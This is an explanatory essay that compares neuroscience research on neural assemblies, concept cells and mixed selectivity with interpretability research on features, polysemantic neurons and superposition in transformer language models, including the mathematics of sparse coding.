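# What neural assembly research suggests about features and superposition in transformers

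## Assemblies, sparse codes, features and superposition

A neural assembly is a group of neurons that tend to fire together and that may act as a unit in perception, memory or thought. Neuroscientists have worked with the idea since 1949. A persistent difficulty is that one neuron can belong to several assemblies, so its firing alone is not enough to tell which of them is active. Researchers who study artificial neural networks face a similar difficulty, because the networks behind current language models seem to represent far more properties of their input than they have neurons, and few of their neurons respond to only one property. Interpretability researchers, who try to explain such networks from their internal activity, call the represented properties "features" and the representation of more features than there are dimensions "superposition".

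### Hebb's proposal

The modern idea of an assembly began with a puzzle about patients who had undergone brain surgery. In *The Organization of Behavior*, the psychologist Donald Hebb (1949) noted that patients who lost large parts of the cortex outside the speech areas often did about as well on intelligence tests as before. One man had an IQ of 160 or higher after surgeons removed a prefrontal lobe. A woman who had lost the whole right half of her cortex scored 115, better than two-thirds of the normal population. Hebb proposed that adult test scores depend mostly on concepts a person has already formed, and that a formed concept survives damage that would have prevented its formation. This raised the question of what a concept physically is, if so many cells can die without destroying it.

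The theories of Hebb's day did not explain activity that continues after a stimulus has gone and helps to select the next response, which is roughly what Hebb meant by thought. In "switchboard" theories, learning connected sensory cells to motor cells as a telephone exchange connects callers. "Field" theories treated the cortex as a uniform medium in which the overall pattern of excitation mattered, regardless of which cells were active.

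Hebb's own mechanism starts from chance connections. Suppose that a visual pattern repeatedly excites two cells, A and B, and that A happens to connect to a third cell, E, which connects to B. Hebb assumed that when one cell repeatedly helps to fire another, growth at the synapse between them makes the second more likely to follow the first. Each appearance of the pattern therefore strengthens the link from A to E. E then fires more reliably when B is firing, which strengthens the link from E to B. Across many cells, this produces an irregular three-dimensional net, full of loops, in which activity could circulate for perhaps half a second. Hebb called it a "cell-assembly". As Brown (2020) recounts from Hebb's papers in *Donald O. Hebb and the Organization of Behavior*, Hebb took the idea of loops from the anatomist Rafael Lorente de Nó, and until September 1948 his manuscript used the word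 "lattice", which described the wiring, instead of "cell-assembly".

The net solves the surgical puzzle because it contains parallel routes. If excitation can reach some point from five directions, any three may be enough to keep the whole net active, so no single cell is essential. Membership can also change slowly, as some cells stop firing in time with the rest and others join. One assembly can help activate the next. Hebb called a chain of these activations a phase sequence and identified it with a train of thought. He acknowledged that, as neurophysiology, the two central chapters "make too many steps of inference without experimental check".

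### Four definitions of an assembly

The neurons in Hebb's assembly fire together and are strongly connected to one another. Activating some of them can activate the rest, and the group's activity affects what happens next. Experimenters have rarely been able to test all of these properties in one preparation, and the word "assembly" has come to mean four different things.

Firing together is the easiest to measure. In *Coordinated neuronal ensembles in primary auditory cortical columns*, Atencio and colleagues (2018) used multi-channel electrodes to record 655 individual neurons in the auditory cortex of anaesthetised rats. They divided the recordings into 10-millisecond bins and used principal and independent component analysis to find groups of neurons that repeatedly fired in the same bins. They found 104 groups across 16 electrode placements, with about seven neurons in each. About 68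 per cent of the neurons belonged to only one group, 9 per cent to none and 23 per cent to more than one.

Neurons with similar tuning fire together whenever a sound suits them all, so the sound alone could have produced the groups. See and colleagues tested this by taking each neuron's spikes from a different repetition of the same sound, which keeps the timing imposed by the sound but removes any other coordination. The method then found fewer and smaller groups. About 72 per cent of groups also had a match between silence and sound. This suggests that the groups were real properties of the local circuit, at least over recordings that mostly lasted less than an hour. However, their boundaries depended partly on the experimenter's choice of time bin, with wider bins giving fewer and larger groups.

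See and colleagues nevertheless called these groups "coordinated neuronal ensembles" rather than cell assemblies. Hebb's assemblies have strong internal connections, and activating a few members should activate all of them. The electrode recordings did not show either property. Nor had anyone linked the rat groups to behaviour, or recorded the cells outside the column that might receive their output. A group that fires together is a candidate for an assembly in Hebb's sense, but other evidence is needed to confirm that it is one.

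*Wiring* is the criterion closest to Hebb's text, but there is little direct evidence of it. The review *Controlling neuronal assemblies* (Folschweiller and Sauer, 2022) points out that neurons that fire together in the mouse prefrontal cortex tend to lie close to one another, and that cortical cells are more likely to be connected at short distances. This fits an interconnected group, but it also fits a group with no internal connections whose members all receive the same input.

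Experimenters who lack a wiring diagram can instead test whether joint activation has an effect. Folschweiller and Sauer describe work in which Carrillo-Reid and colleagues used shaped laser light to make chosen neurons in the visual cortex fire together repeatedly. Afterwards the neurons kept firing together spontaneously, and stimulating single members could reactivate the group. Hebb's theory predicts this recovery of a whole pattern from a part, which is called pattern completion. Joint activation can also affect behaviour, but that is a separate finding, since a group might complete itself without changing anything else in the brain.

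In *Neural syntax*, György Buzsáki (2010) proposed defining an assembly by its effect on a receiving cell. An assembly is then whatever set of neurons makes that cell fire by firing within a short window. He calls the receiving cell a *reader*, as a metaphor for a mechanism that sums its inputs and produces a measurable output. The window is the time over which the receiving cell can add up its inputs, about 10 to 30 milliseconds in the main cells of the waking cortex. This range agrees with an independent measurement in the hippocampus, where the firing of other neurons best predicted a neuron's spikes at a median timescale of 23 milliseconds.

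The main argument for this view is that cortical synapses are weak. Folschweiller and Sauer cite a measurement of about 0.11 millivolts for the effect of one such connection in the mouse, and 0.2 to 0.4 millivolts in humans. A cell usually needs a rise of many millivolts to fire, so a single input has almost no effect, and a synchronous group is the smallest unit that can reliably make the cell fire. On this view, the group's members don't need to be connected to each other. Membership also depends on the receiving cell. Two different sets of neurons that make the same cell fire are equivalent for that cell, but another cell may respond to them differently.

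This idea remained mostly theoretical for fifteen years. Pompili, Todorova and colleagues then recorded the prefrontal cortex and the amygdala of four rats at the same time for *Adaptive communication between cell assemblies and "reader" neurons shapes flexible brain dynamics* (2025). During sleep, they found 347 pairs in which a prefrontal group fired and an amygdala neuron reliably followed 10 to 30 milliseconds later, and 502 pairs in the opposite direction. The receiving neurons responded more strongly to one spike from each of two members than to two spikes from the same member, provided that the spikes came within about 25 milliseconds of each other. Their response to the group also exceeded the sum of their responses to its members. Pompili and colleagues called a group only a "candidate" assembly until it had passed this test. The sleep data are recordings without stimulation, so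 a third region that drives both areas could account for some of the timing. But the pairings changed with learning, which a fixed common input would not easily explain.

### Local, sparse and dense codes

Definitions of an assembly leave open how many neurons it should contain. *Neural correlates of sparse coding and dimensionality reduction* (Beyeler, Rounds and colleagues, 2019) describes a scale of options, from a local code, in which a single neuron represents each thing, to a dense code, in which every neuron helps represent everything. A sparse code lies between them and uses a small fraction of the neurons at a time.

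The trade-off between the number of possible patterns and their overlap appears even with ten neurons that are each either on or off. There are 10 patterns with one active neuron, 45 with two and 252 with five. Patterns with one active neuron never share a neuron, while any given pair shares a neuron with 16 of the other 44 pairs, and any given set of five shares at least one with 250 of the other 251 sets.

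Overlap does little harm when only one pattern is active, but it can create ambiguity when two are active together. In the local code, the two active neurons identify both things. In the code with two active neurons per pattern, if neurons 1, 2, 3 and 4 are on, the active patterns could be 1-2 and 3-4, 1-3 and 2-4, or 1-4 and 2-3. With five active neurons per pattern, two patterns can turn on all ten neurons, and 126 different pairs of patterns would produce that same result. For a fixed number of neurons, there is therefore a trade-off between how many alternatives a code can represent and how well it can keep several things apart at once.

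The word "sparse" can describe low activity among the neurons in a brain area, or it can refer to *sparse coding*, a theory about how to describe an input. Beyeler and colleagues warn that one does not imply the other. In the version of sparse coding that Bruno Olshausen and David Field developed for vision, an image is a weighted sum of elementary patterns from a large stock, with most of the weights near zero. When they fitted this model to natural images, the elementary patterns resembled the preferred stimuli of cells in the primary visual cortex. The theory of features uses the same weighted sum.

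### Features and superposition in transformers

Most current language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and keeps a list of numbers for each token, typically thousands of entries long. This list is the *residual stream*. Each layer computes something from it and adds the result back. *Attention* brings in information from the lists of other tokens, which in most language models are only the earlier ones. The other main component, the multilayer perceptron (MLP), works on each token separately. In its basic form, it multiplies the list by a matrix, applies a simple nonlinear function to each result, and multiplies by a second matrix to get what it adds to the stream. The numbers between the two matrices are the *MLP neurons*. They have graded values instead of spikes, and no connections to one another.

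An MLP neuron is a natural thing to examine because the nonlinear function acts on each neuron separately. The entries of the residual stream are not special in this way, because one could rotate the whole space, undo the rotation in the weights that follow, and have an equivalent network with different entries. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) therefore reserves the word "neuron" for axes that the architecture makes special, and treats a feature as a *direction* in the space of activations, which need not line up with any axis. "This text is in French" would be one direction, and how far the activations extend along it would indicate how strongly the property is present. Word embeddings, the lists of numbers that stand for words, provide a well-known piece of evidence for this view. Subtracting "man" from "king" and adding "woman" gives a result close to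 "queen".

In the notation of Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, a recent survey, the model is

h = Wf = f₁w₁ + f₂w₂ + … + f_d w_d

Here f lists the values of d features, h is the activity of a layer with m dimensions, and each column wᵢ of the matrix W is the direction of one feature. When d is larger than m, the directions cannot all be at right angles to each other, so some must overlap.

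For example, three features can be represented in two dimensions by directions of length one, set 120 degrees apart. If only the first feature is present, with value 1, then reading h along each direction (by taking the dot product) gives 1, −½ and −½. The two negative readings are *interference*, an error caused purely by overlap. A ReLU, which sets negative numbers to zero, removes them and recovers the features exactly. If two features are present, each with value 1, the readings are ½, ½ and −1, and the ReLU returns both features at half strength. If all three are present with value 1, the directions cancel and h is zero. The scheme works as long as features rarely occur together, which is why sparsity matters so much to the theory.

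The ten-neuron code fits the same equation. Each pair of neurons is a direction with two ones and eight zeros, and the 45 pairs form the columns of a 10-by-45 matrix W. The code is ambiguous because activating pairs 1-2 and 3-4 gives the same h as activating 1-3 and 2-4, even though the lists f differ. Overlapping assemblies are therefore a case of the model if their activities simply add. But firing rates cannot be negative, so two patterns of raw firing never point in opposing directions, and their interference always adds. The trick with the three arrows therefore does not work for them, and a decoder would need a threshold or some inhibition to do the same job.

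*Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (2026) also gives a typical ordering of the counts: there are far fewer active features than neurons, far fewer neurons than features, and far fewer features than patterns that active features can form. A thousand features with exactly ten active allow about 2.6 × 10²³ patterns. The features are sparse, but the neurons need not be, since even one active feature can give every entry of h a nonzero value. In Olshausen and Field's account of vision, the cortical neurons correspond to the sparse list f, whereas the transformer layer that researchers record corresponds to the sum h. Anyone comparing a sparse recording from the cortex with a sparse feature in a language model therefore has to say whether each corresponds to f or to h.

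Long before this, neuroscientists had described distributed codes, in which many units together represent each item. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2026), a study of features in the language model Claude 3 Sonnet, calls superposition a subtype of distributed representation. Superposition adds the claim that a layer represents more features than it has dimensions. Finding a *polysemantic* neuron, one that responds to unrelated things, does not establish that claim. Shi and colleagues show why with two features at right angles in a layer of two neurons. If both directions are turned by 45 degrees, each neuron responds to both features, but the directions still don't overlap and there are no more features than dimensions. Their definition, which sharpens the one from 2022, requires that the directions overlap and that a single decoder of a stated kind can recover each feature to within a stated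 error. The kind of decoder matters because one with a ReLU can recover two rarely active features from a single dimension almost without loss, while any purely linear decoder misses at least half the variance of each.

Elhage and colleagues argued that directions are the natural format for a network's representations because most of its computation consists of linear maps. It is now hard to doubt that networks represent many properties as directions, but they may not represent everything this way. The days of the week repeat in a cycle, so a circle in a plane suits them better than a line. A *subspace*, a set of directions treated as one unit, would then be the better description. A network might also represent four colours and five shapes with nine directions, and a researcher who looked for single directions could list twenty coloured shapes and miss that structure. Some knowledge may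 have no direction, because a network can follow a rule through the way its weights transform activity, without any activity that stands for the rule. These are reasons to treat the direction model as a hypothesis about some of what a network represents, and to be wary of methods that assume it covers everything.

The most widely used of those methods is the *sparse autoencoder*, a second network that learns to rebuild a layer's activations from a few active entries in a large dictionary of directions. Each entry, called a *latent*, is an estimate of a feature, much as a group of co-firing neurons is an estimate of an assembly.

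### The same four questions about a feature

The definitions of an assembly apply fairly directly to features. A latent is identified from regularities in activity, as the groups in the rat auditory cortex were, so by itself it meets only the standard of firing together. Testing whether it has an effect means changing the activity along its direction and checking whether the network's output changes. Interpretability researchers can do this far more easily than neuroscientists can, because they can set any activation to any value.

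In a transformer, Buzsáki's question becomes whether a later layer uses the direction. A researcher may be able to read a property from activations even if no later layer uses it, and Shi and colleagues stress that a feature that is easy to describe in words may play no part in what the network does. They grade claims about features on a six-level scale. Showing that an outside decoder can read a property supports a claim near the bottom, while claims near the top require an intervention and a measured change in behaviour.

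Of the properties of an assembly, wiring has the weakest counterpart in a transformer. MLP neurons in the same layer do not excite each other, so activity cannot reverberate among them, and part of a pattern cannot activate the rest as Hebb imagined. The nearest counterpart is the set of weights that write a direction into the residual stream, together with the later weights that read it. Researchers can inspect all of these weights, but they can inspect the full wiring of hardly any assembly in a living brain.

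Neuroscientists have spent decades finding groups of neurons that satisfy one of these definitions, then discovering how much work it takes to show that they satisfy another. The question is whether what they learned about overlapping assemblies should change how interpretability researchers define and look for features, or whether brains and transformers differ too much for the lessons to apply.

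## What recordings show about neurons that respond to several things

Much of the evidence about overlapping assemblies comes from recording which neurons respond to each of many inputs, without intervening in the system. Some neurons deep in the human temporal lobe seem to respond to a single person, while many prefrontal neurons respond to combinations that are hard to put into words. Language models contain similar extremes of selectivity. In both fields, it's easy to draw conclusions that the recordings don't support.

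### How researchers found concept cells

Drugs fail to control seizures in about a quarter of people with epilepsy, and surgeons may then consider removing the tissue where the seizures start. If scans and scalp recordings don't locate it, they implant electrodes and monitor the patient for days or weeks. *Single-cell recordings in the human medial temporal lobe* (Rey, Ison and colleagues, 2014) describes how researchers use this time to record the spikes of individual neurons, through wires 40 micrometres wide that stick out from the tip of each electrode. The neurons are in the hippocampus, the amygdala and the cortex around them. These areas make up the medial temporal lobe, which people need for remembering facts and events.

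The patient views about 100 pictures of celebrities, relatives, landmarks and animals on a laptop. Each picture appears six times, for one second each time. Software then sorts the spikes by shape, because one wire often picks up several neurons. Without this step, the most selective neurons are easy to miss. In one 16-minute recording with 17,439 spikes, the neuron that responded to the Taj Mahal fired only 1 per cent of them, and its response was invisible in the unsorted signal.

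After finding which picture excites which neuron, the experimenters run a second session with other pictures of the same person, the written name, and the name in a synthetic voice. The most famous of these neurons responded to seven different pictures of Jennifer Aniston. Researchers call neurons that respond across these tests concept cells because they respond to something more abstract than a visual pattern.

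Researchers can't count all the neurons that respond to one concept, so they infer the share from how often a sampled neuron responds to a sampled picture, allowing for the many neurons that respond to none. *When shared concept cells support associations* (Gastaldi, Schwalger and colleagues, 2021) uses an estimate of about 0.23 per cent, which is best treated as an order of magnitude. Experimenters choose pictures that matter to the patient, and medial temporal neurons respond more to those, which raises the estimate, while imperfect spike sorting lowers it by hiding some responses.

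The same figure gives a rough estimate of how many concepts one neuron responds to. If each concept activates 0.23 per cent of neurons, the average neuron responds to 0.23 per cent of concepts. That would be 23 concepts for someone who knows 10,000 people, places and things, and 69 for someone who knows 30,000. The totals of 10,000 and 30,000 are guesses, but any plausible total gives well over one concept per neuron.

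### Why they are not grandmother cells

People often call these neurons "grandmother cells". *The Value of Failure in Science* (Barwich, 2019) traces the term to a joke that the neuroscientist Jerome Lettvin told students in 1969, about a fictional surgeon who removed the brain cells that encoded a patient's mother and then moved on to grandmothers. The joke turned into a hypothesis, but it was never clear whether such a cell should respond to one's own grandmother or to any grandmother, or whether it should respond to her voice as well as her face.

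Researchers regularly find concept cells even though they sample only a hundred or so of the many millions of neurons in the region, so there must be a great many of these cells for each concept. If only a handful responded to Jennifer Aniston, an experimenter would almost never find one. This is evidence against the idea that each concept has only one cell, or a handful, that responds to it and to nothing else.

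The "nothing else" part is harder to judge from a recording, because a neuron can look exclusive when it isn't. Suppose a neuron responds to 23 concepts out of 10,000, and one of the 100 pictures on the laptop shows one of them. The chance that the other 99 pictures, drawn at random, show none of its other 22 concepts is about 80 per cent. So a neuron that responds to dozens of concepts would usually seem to respond to only one. Labeling a neuron in a language model from a short list of inputs carries the same risk.

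Neurons respond to a second picture more often than this calculation implies. De Falco, Ison and colleagues (2016), in *Long-term coding of personal and universal associations underlying the memory web*, analysed 99 sessions with 49 patients. Of the 260 well-isolated neurons that responded to at least one picture, 129 responded to more than one. If every neuron had an independent 0.23 per cent chance of responding to each of 100 pictures, only about one in nine of the responsive neurons would respond to more than one. Some neurons may be less selective than others. Many of the pictures were also related, rather than a random sample of concepts, and this affects how often a neuron responds to more than one.

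### How De Falco and colleagues measured overlap

De Falco and colleagues tested whether the different concepts a neuron responds to are related. In 24 sessions, patients rated how strongly they associated 10 to 15 of the pictures with one another. One hippocampal neuron responded to three of the patient's relatives and to two celebrities whom the patient connected with one of those relatives. On a standardised scale, the average association between the pictures that excited this neuron was 0.89, compared with 0.12 between those pictures and the rest.

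Rating every pair among 100 pictures would take thousands of judgements, so for the full set of sessions the researchers used a search engine to estimate how closely pictures were associated. Their score compared the number of web pages that mention both names with the number that mention each alone. It agreed reasonably well with the patients' own ratings, and on this measure too, pairs of pictures that excited the same neuron were more closely associated than other pairs. The result held within categories such as actors, so shared category alone didn't explain it, and neither did visual similarity or fame.

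Another possibility was that the neuron encoded only one of the concepts, and that the other pictures reminded the patient of it. In an earlier experiment, neurons took about 409 milliseconds on average to respond to a recalled picture. The responses here came after about 253 milliseconds, which makes this explanation unlikely.

To estimate overlap, they took each neuron that responded to one picture and measured how often it also responded to a second, depending on how closely the two were associated. They included neurons that responded to only one picture, because excluding them would have inflated the probability. The probability levelled off at about 4 per cent for closely associated concepts and was below 1 per cent for unrelated ones. Gastaldi and colleagues treat these figures as the fraction of one assembly that also belongs to the other, and give 4 to 5 per cent for associated pairs.

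If each concept recruited its neurons at random, a second concept would include 0.23 per cent of the first concept's neurons. In a population of a million neurons, each concept would have 2,300, and two random concepts would share about five. Associated concepts would share around 100, which is far more than chance, but at least 95 per cent of each assembly would still be outside the other. Finding out what the shared neurons do for memory requires models and interventions.

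Two further findings make it hard to use this overlap to map how concepts are related. Neurons on the same electrode did not tend to respond to related concepts, so a neuron's position does not indicate what it responds to. Each neuron also captured very few of the available associations. For example, one responded to two of the researchers running the experiment but not to a third. Only 19 per cent of the units that De Falco and colleagues tested individually had a response pattern that matched the web associations better than chance.

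Still, interpretability researchers usually worry about overlap between unrelated features, which theories of superposition treat as a drawback. The things that a single concept cell responds to tend to be related, so the overlap itself may carry information. This may not hold for the rest of the brain, though. *Concept Cells and the Neural Bases of Human Memory*, a review by Arruda and Quian Quiroga (2026), contrasts concept cells with the more distributed representations that the neocortex uses for general knowledge.

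### Mixed selectivity in the prefrontal cortex

Prefrontal neurons often respond to an object in one task but not in another, or to one object only when it follows another particular object. Orhan and Ma (2014), in *Neural Population Coding of Multiple Stimuli*, cite Rigotti and colleagues for the view that this mixed selectivity is crucial for tasks in which the right response depends on context. Experimenters have tended to concentrate on neurons that are easier to describe.

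In the 2013 experiment behind that view, monkeys saw two objects from a set of four, one after the other, and had to remember the objects and their order. In the recognition task, they then saw another sequence and reported whether it was the same. In the recall task, they saw several objects at once and had to look at the two remembered ones in the right order. The 12 possible sequences and two tasks made 24 conditions. The analysis used 237 prefrontal neurons.

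Rigotti's group asked how many dimensions the 24 patterns of activity occupied, because this limits what a downstream neuron can do with them. For example, two objects and two tasks give four conditions. If one neuron signals the object and another signals the task, the conditions sit at the corners of a square. A downstream neuron that adds up its inputs and fires above a threshold divides the square with a straight line, which allows 14 of the 16 ways of sorting the corners into two groups. The other two put opposite corners together, as in "fire for object A during recall and for object B during recognition". Adding a third neuron that fires for only one of the four combinations lifts that corner out of the plane, which makes all 16 groupings possible.

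There are about 16.8 million ways to assign 24 conditions to two groups. The number of these groupings that a linear readout can separate correctly grows exponentially with the number of dimensions, so Rigotti's group estimated the dimensionality from the logarithm of that number. They required the readout to work on trials it had not been fitted to, because otherwise noise alone would have made the patterns look high-dimensional.

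For comparison, they simulated a population in which each neuron responded to only one variable: the task, the first object or the second object. However many such neurons there are, their average patterns can span at most eight dimensions (one for the overall level of activity, one for the task and three for each object). Neurons that add their responses to the three variables have the same limit, so mixing variables raises the limit only if the mixing is nonlinear. The recorded population's dimensionality was much higher, approaching the maximum of 24.

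A decoder could also recover each variable from the population despite the mixing, even after the analysts had removed single neurons' selectivity for that variable. For example, a neuron might fire for object A during recall and for object B during recognition. On average it fires equally often in both tasks, so its firing alone cannot be used to identify the task. A decoder that also receives the object's identity can determine the task exactly.

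When the monkeys made mistakes, the dimensionality of the neural activity collapsed, although the objects they had seen could still be decoded. This links the nonlinear part of the activity to behaviour more closely than most recordings do, but it is still a correlation. A lapse of attention might have caused both the collapse and the mistake.

It is less certain how common this kind of mixing is. *More Prominent Nonlinear Mixed Selectivity in the Dorsolateral Prefrontal than Posterior Parietal Cortex* (2022) reports only limited nonlinear selectivity in both areas, with more in the prefrontal one. The amount probably depends on the task and on the test used to detect it.

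The prefrontal population had 237 neurons and the experiment had only 24 conditions, so the population did not need to fit many things into few dimensions. The mixing spread a few variables across more dimensions than they required. Superposition in transformers is nearly the reverse, because it represents many features in fewer dimensions.

### When mixing makes things harder to separate

Responding to combinations was useful in the monkeys' task, but mixing can be harmful when the brain has to keep two things apart. Neurons in the inferior temporal cortex, a late stage of visual processing, often respond to a pair of objects with roughly the average of their responses to each one. Orhan and Ma calculated how harmful this averaging is.

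In their model, two groups of neurons respond to two stimuli, such as two orientations. Each neuron's average response is a weighted average of what it would give to either stimulus alone, and the groups weight the stimuli differently. Random variation comes on top. They measured the smallest error that any unbiased decoder could achieve, using Fisher information, which expresses how precisely a noisy response pins down a stimulus. For a symmetric pair, the variance of the best estimate of one stimulus is

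I₁₁ / (I₁₁² − I₁₂²)

Here I₁₁ is the information about one stimulus when the other is known, and I₁₂ reflects how similarly the two stimuli affect the population. As I₁₂ approaches I₁₁, the variance grows without limit. This happens, for example, when every neuron averages two similar orientations equally, because if one tilts slightly clockwise and the other slightly anticlockwise, their effects nearly cancel and the population response hardly changes.

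If the noise is independent and of constant size, equal averaging doubles the variance compared with a population in which each group responds to only one stimulus. This is true even when changes in the two stimuli have unrelated effects on the averaging population. If those effects have a correlation of 0.9, the variance is more than ten times as large as when each group responds to only one stimulus.

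Orhan and Ma found that mixing usually does more damage than even a large drop in firing rates or a large increase in noise, and that the damage grows with the number of objects. They suggest that this is why attention helps mainly by selecting one stimulus and suppressing the others. A divisive rule, in which one stimulus scales down the response to another, did much less damage than averaging. Variation in the weights from neuron to neuron also helped, because the two stimuli then push the population's response in more distinct directions.

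*Nonlinear mixed selectivity supports reliable neural computation*, a theoretical paper from 2020, finds that some nonlinear mixing almost always makes a code more reliable and efficient than none. This sounds like the opposite conclusion, but the paper concerns neurons that respond to particular combinations of a stimulus's features, whereas averaging blurs separate stimuli together. So knowing that a code is mixed isn't enough to judge whether it is good or bad. Decoding depends on how distinct the effects of different things are across the whole population, and the same issue arises for feature directions in a transformer.

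### Selectivity in language models

Few neurons in language models look like concept cells. The essay *Superposition is not "just" neuron polysemanticity* (2024) cites a study in which GPT-4 wrote a short explanation for each of the 307,000 neurons in a version of GPT-2. The explanations accounted for more than half of the variation in activity for only 5,203 neurons, or under 2 per cent. That result concerns one old model, and more recent work has examined how selectivity changes as models grow.

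Dravid, Bahri and colleagues (2026), in *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale*, studied neurons that recur in separately trained models, which they call Rosetta neurons. They ran two language models on the same text, about 10 million tokens, and correlated the activity of every pair of MLP neurons across the two models. Two neurons counted as a match if each correlated most strongly with the other. They repeated this for model pairs ranging from about 100 million to 30 billion parameters, and did something similar for vision models.

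The number of matches grew as the number of neurons raised to a power between about 0.5 and 0.7. At that rate, a fiftyfold increase from 40,000 to 2 million neurons would multiply the number of matching neurons by 7 to 16 and reduce their share of all neurons by a factor of 3 to 7. Untrained networks produced few matches and showed no trend with size, so the matching procedure alone did not create the pattern.

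The matched neurons also became more selective in larger models, while the rest did not. In language models, Dravid and colleagues gave a neuron a high selectivity score if its output weights strongly promoted or suppressed a few specific words. In vision models, they gave GPT-5.4 the 20 images that most excited each neuron and asked whether the images had a single coherent theme. By that measure, matched neurons became more monosemantic as models grew, and unmatched neurons became less monosemantic.

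In a model with 6.9 billion parameters, one matched neuron identified JavaScript in a mixture of programming languages almost perfectly, scoring 0.98 out of 1. An unmatched neuron that also seemed to respond to JavaScript scored 0.09. Both would have looked like JavaScript neurons if judged only by the inputs that activate them most, which is much the same problem as with the 100 pictures.

To explain the trend, Dravid and colleagues propose that a network has a limited capacity for giving features clean neurons of their own, and uses it on the most useful ones. With more capacity, more features get their own neurons and the existing clean neurons become cleaner, but the number of less useful features grows faster still. Their mathematics reproduces both the slow growth and the widening gap. However, it assumes that the network has more features than neurons, so the good fit isn't independent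 evidence of superposition. The matching also favours clean neurons, because a neuron that mixes features in a way specific to one model is unlikely to have a close match in another. That would produce some gap at any model size, though it wouldn't by itself make the gap widen.

Word inputs create a different measurement problem. A neuron that is active for both "river bank" and "savings bank" looks polysemantic, but it may just be responding to the word "bank". In *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?*, Ait Hou and Hwa (2026) separated the two possibilities with pairs of sentences that shared a word, a meaning, both or neither. They measured how similar the MLP activity was at the target word, using 407 words with multiple meanings and nine models with 110 million to 70 billion parameters.

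In every model, the same word with different meanings produced more similar activity than different words with the same meaning. In Llama 2 70B, the largest model, the average similarities were 0.117 and 0.076 respectively. For neurons classed as polysemantic by a standard score, about 57 per cent of the pairs of inputs that activated them shared a word form. The test set was made up of ambiguous words, so the figure for ordinary text would be lower. Depending on the model and layer, between 18 and 36 per cent of the sparse autoencoder latents active on these words failed to distinguish their meanings, and a dictionary four times as large did no better.

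It is less clear how much this inflates estimates of superposition. When Ait Hou and Hwa corrected the standard score for word-form neurons in GPT-2, only 6.5 to 10.4 per cent of the flagged neurons lost the label "polysemantic", although they regard this as a lower bound. Their most striking example is a latent that responds to 232 ambiguous words, but it is active on almost half of all inputs, so it is hard to see it as a detector of any word form. The relative advantage of word form over meaning falls from 0.74 to 0.29 through the layers of GPT-2, and their measurements on the raw input vectors lie between 0.71 and 0.88. The signal therefore seems to be present in the input and to fade as the network computes the word's meaning, although they argue that the effect isn't merely inherited from the input.

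Even so, the basic warning holds, and researchers who study concept cells had already built a control for it into their experiments. They used a person's photograph, written name and spoken name, which share a meaning but hardly any form, so a neuron that responds to all three cannot be responding to a shared spelling.

### What a rotation does to a recording

Someone with a perfect record of how every neuron responds could still be wrong about superposition. Adding numbers to the two-neuron example from Shi and colleagues illustrates this.

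Suppose two features have directions (1, 0) and (0, 1), so that each has its own neuron. If the first feature has value 3 and the second has value 1, the neurons' activities are 3 and 1. Rotating both directions by 45 degrees, to (0.71, 0.71) and (−0.71, 0.71), changes the activities for the same input to about 1.41 and 2.83. Each neuron now responds to both features, so if the features were "French text" and "chemistry", both neurons would look polysemantic.

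But nothing has been lost or compressed. Reading the activity along the first direction gives 1.41 × 0.71 + 2.83 × 0.71, which is 3 up to rounding error, and reading it along the second direction gives 1. This works for any two values, however often the features occur together, unlike with the three directions set 120 degrees apart. Someone looking at one neuron at a time could easily mistake one arrangement for the other.

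The nonlinear function gives a network some reason to keep features aligned with its MLP neurons, but the incentive may be weak. *Superposition is not "just" neuron polysemanticity* gives several ways in which mixed neurons could arise without superposition. Training may stop at a solution that works well but is untidy. Features that usually occur together may share a neuron. The computation may also need the mixture. To multiply x by y, for example, a network can use the identity

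xy = ¼[(x + y)² − (x − y)²]

and approximate the two squares with simple neurons. Each neuron then responds to both x and y, although there are only two quantities to represent and no shortage of dimensions.

### Mixed selectivity, polysemanticity and superposition

Mixed selectivity, polysemanticity and superposition are different properties. Mixed selectivity describes how a neuron responds to variables that an experimenter chose and controlled, such as object and task. A neuron is called polysemantic when the things it responds to seem unrelated, but that judgement can change when someone notices a shared spelling or a shared acquaintance. Superposition means that a whole layer has more features than dimensions.

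A neuron can therefore have mixed selectivity without being polysemantic. A neuron that fires only for object A during recall combines two variables, but it responds to a single, easily described situation. Superposition implies that at least some neurons take part in several features, but the rotation shows that neurons can do this without superposition.

Assemblies of concept cells overlap, and one neuron probably helps represent dozens of concepts. These concepts could still be fewer than the dimensions, because the medial temporal lobe has many millions of neurons and a person knows perhaps tens of thousands of people, places and things. But the region may also represent much else, such as individual episodes, and the total could then exceed the number of dimensions. Nobody has a full list of what it represents.

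To argue for superposition from recorded activity, a researcher would also have to show that a decoder can recover the features when several are present at once. Standard screening sessions can't test this, because the patient sees only one picture at a time.

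## Mathematical limits on storing and reading overlapping patterns

Whether a decoder can tell several active features apart depends partly on how many features there are, how many are active at once, how many dimensions carry them and what kind of decoder reads them. Shi and colleagues point out that seemingly conflicting results often differ in one of these respects. The mathematical theory comes from sparse coding, which began as a model of vision, and compressed sensing, a branch of signal processing.

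### Sparse coding in the visual cortex

Simple cells, a common type of neuron in the primary visual cortex, respond to edges or bars in one small part of the visual field, at one orientation and within a limited range of widths. Olshausen and Field (1996), in *Emergence of simple-cell receptive field properties by learning a sparse code*, tried to derive all three properties from the statistics of natural images, which earlier learning algorithms had not managed. They looked for patterns and weights that minimise

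‖I − Σᵢ aᵢφᵢ‖² + λ Σᵢ S(aᵢ)

Here I is a patch of an image, the φᵢ are elementary patterns and the aᵢ are their weights. The left-hand term is the squared error in rebuilding the patch. The right-hand term is a penalty that grows as weights move away from zero, and λ sets how much sparsity matters relative to accuracy. The algorithm finds the best weights for each patch with the patterns fixed, then adjusts the patterns to reduce the remaining error, and repeats.

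The learned patterns were local, oriented and limited in width, like the preferred stimuli of simple cells, even though this objective does not specify edges. An edge lines up many pixels at once, and correlations between pairs of pixels do not capture that alignment. A single edge-shaped pattern can describe the edge with one weight.

This explains well why such cells might be useful, but it is weaker evidence about what the cortex computes. The original model allowed negative weights, but firing rates cannot be negative. Patrik Hoyer later required all the values to be zero or positive, and Beyeler and colleagues judge that the resulting patterns resemble the real cells more closely. They also note newer evidence that activity in the primary visual cortex may be less sparse than researchers had thought.

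In a follow-up, *Sparse coding with an overcomplete basis set*, Olshausen and Field (1997) used more patterns than the images had effective dimensions. The patterns then overlap, and many different sets of weights rebuild the same image equally well. The penalty selects a sparse set, so the right weight for one pattern depends on which others are in use. If one pattern already accounts for an edge, a similar pattern should get little or no weight. A cell that applied a fixed filter to the image could not make this adjustment.

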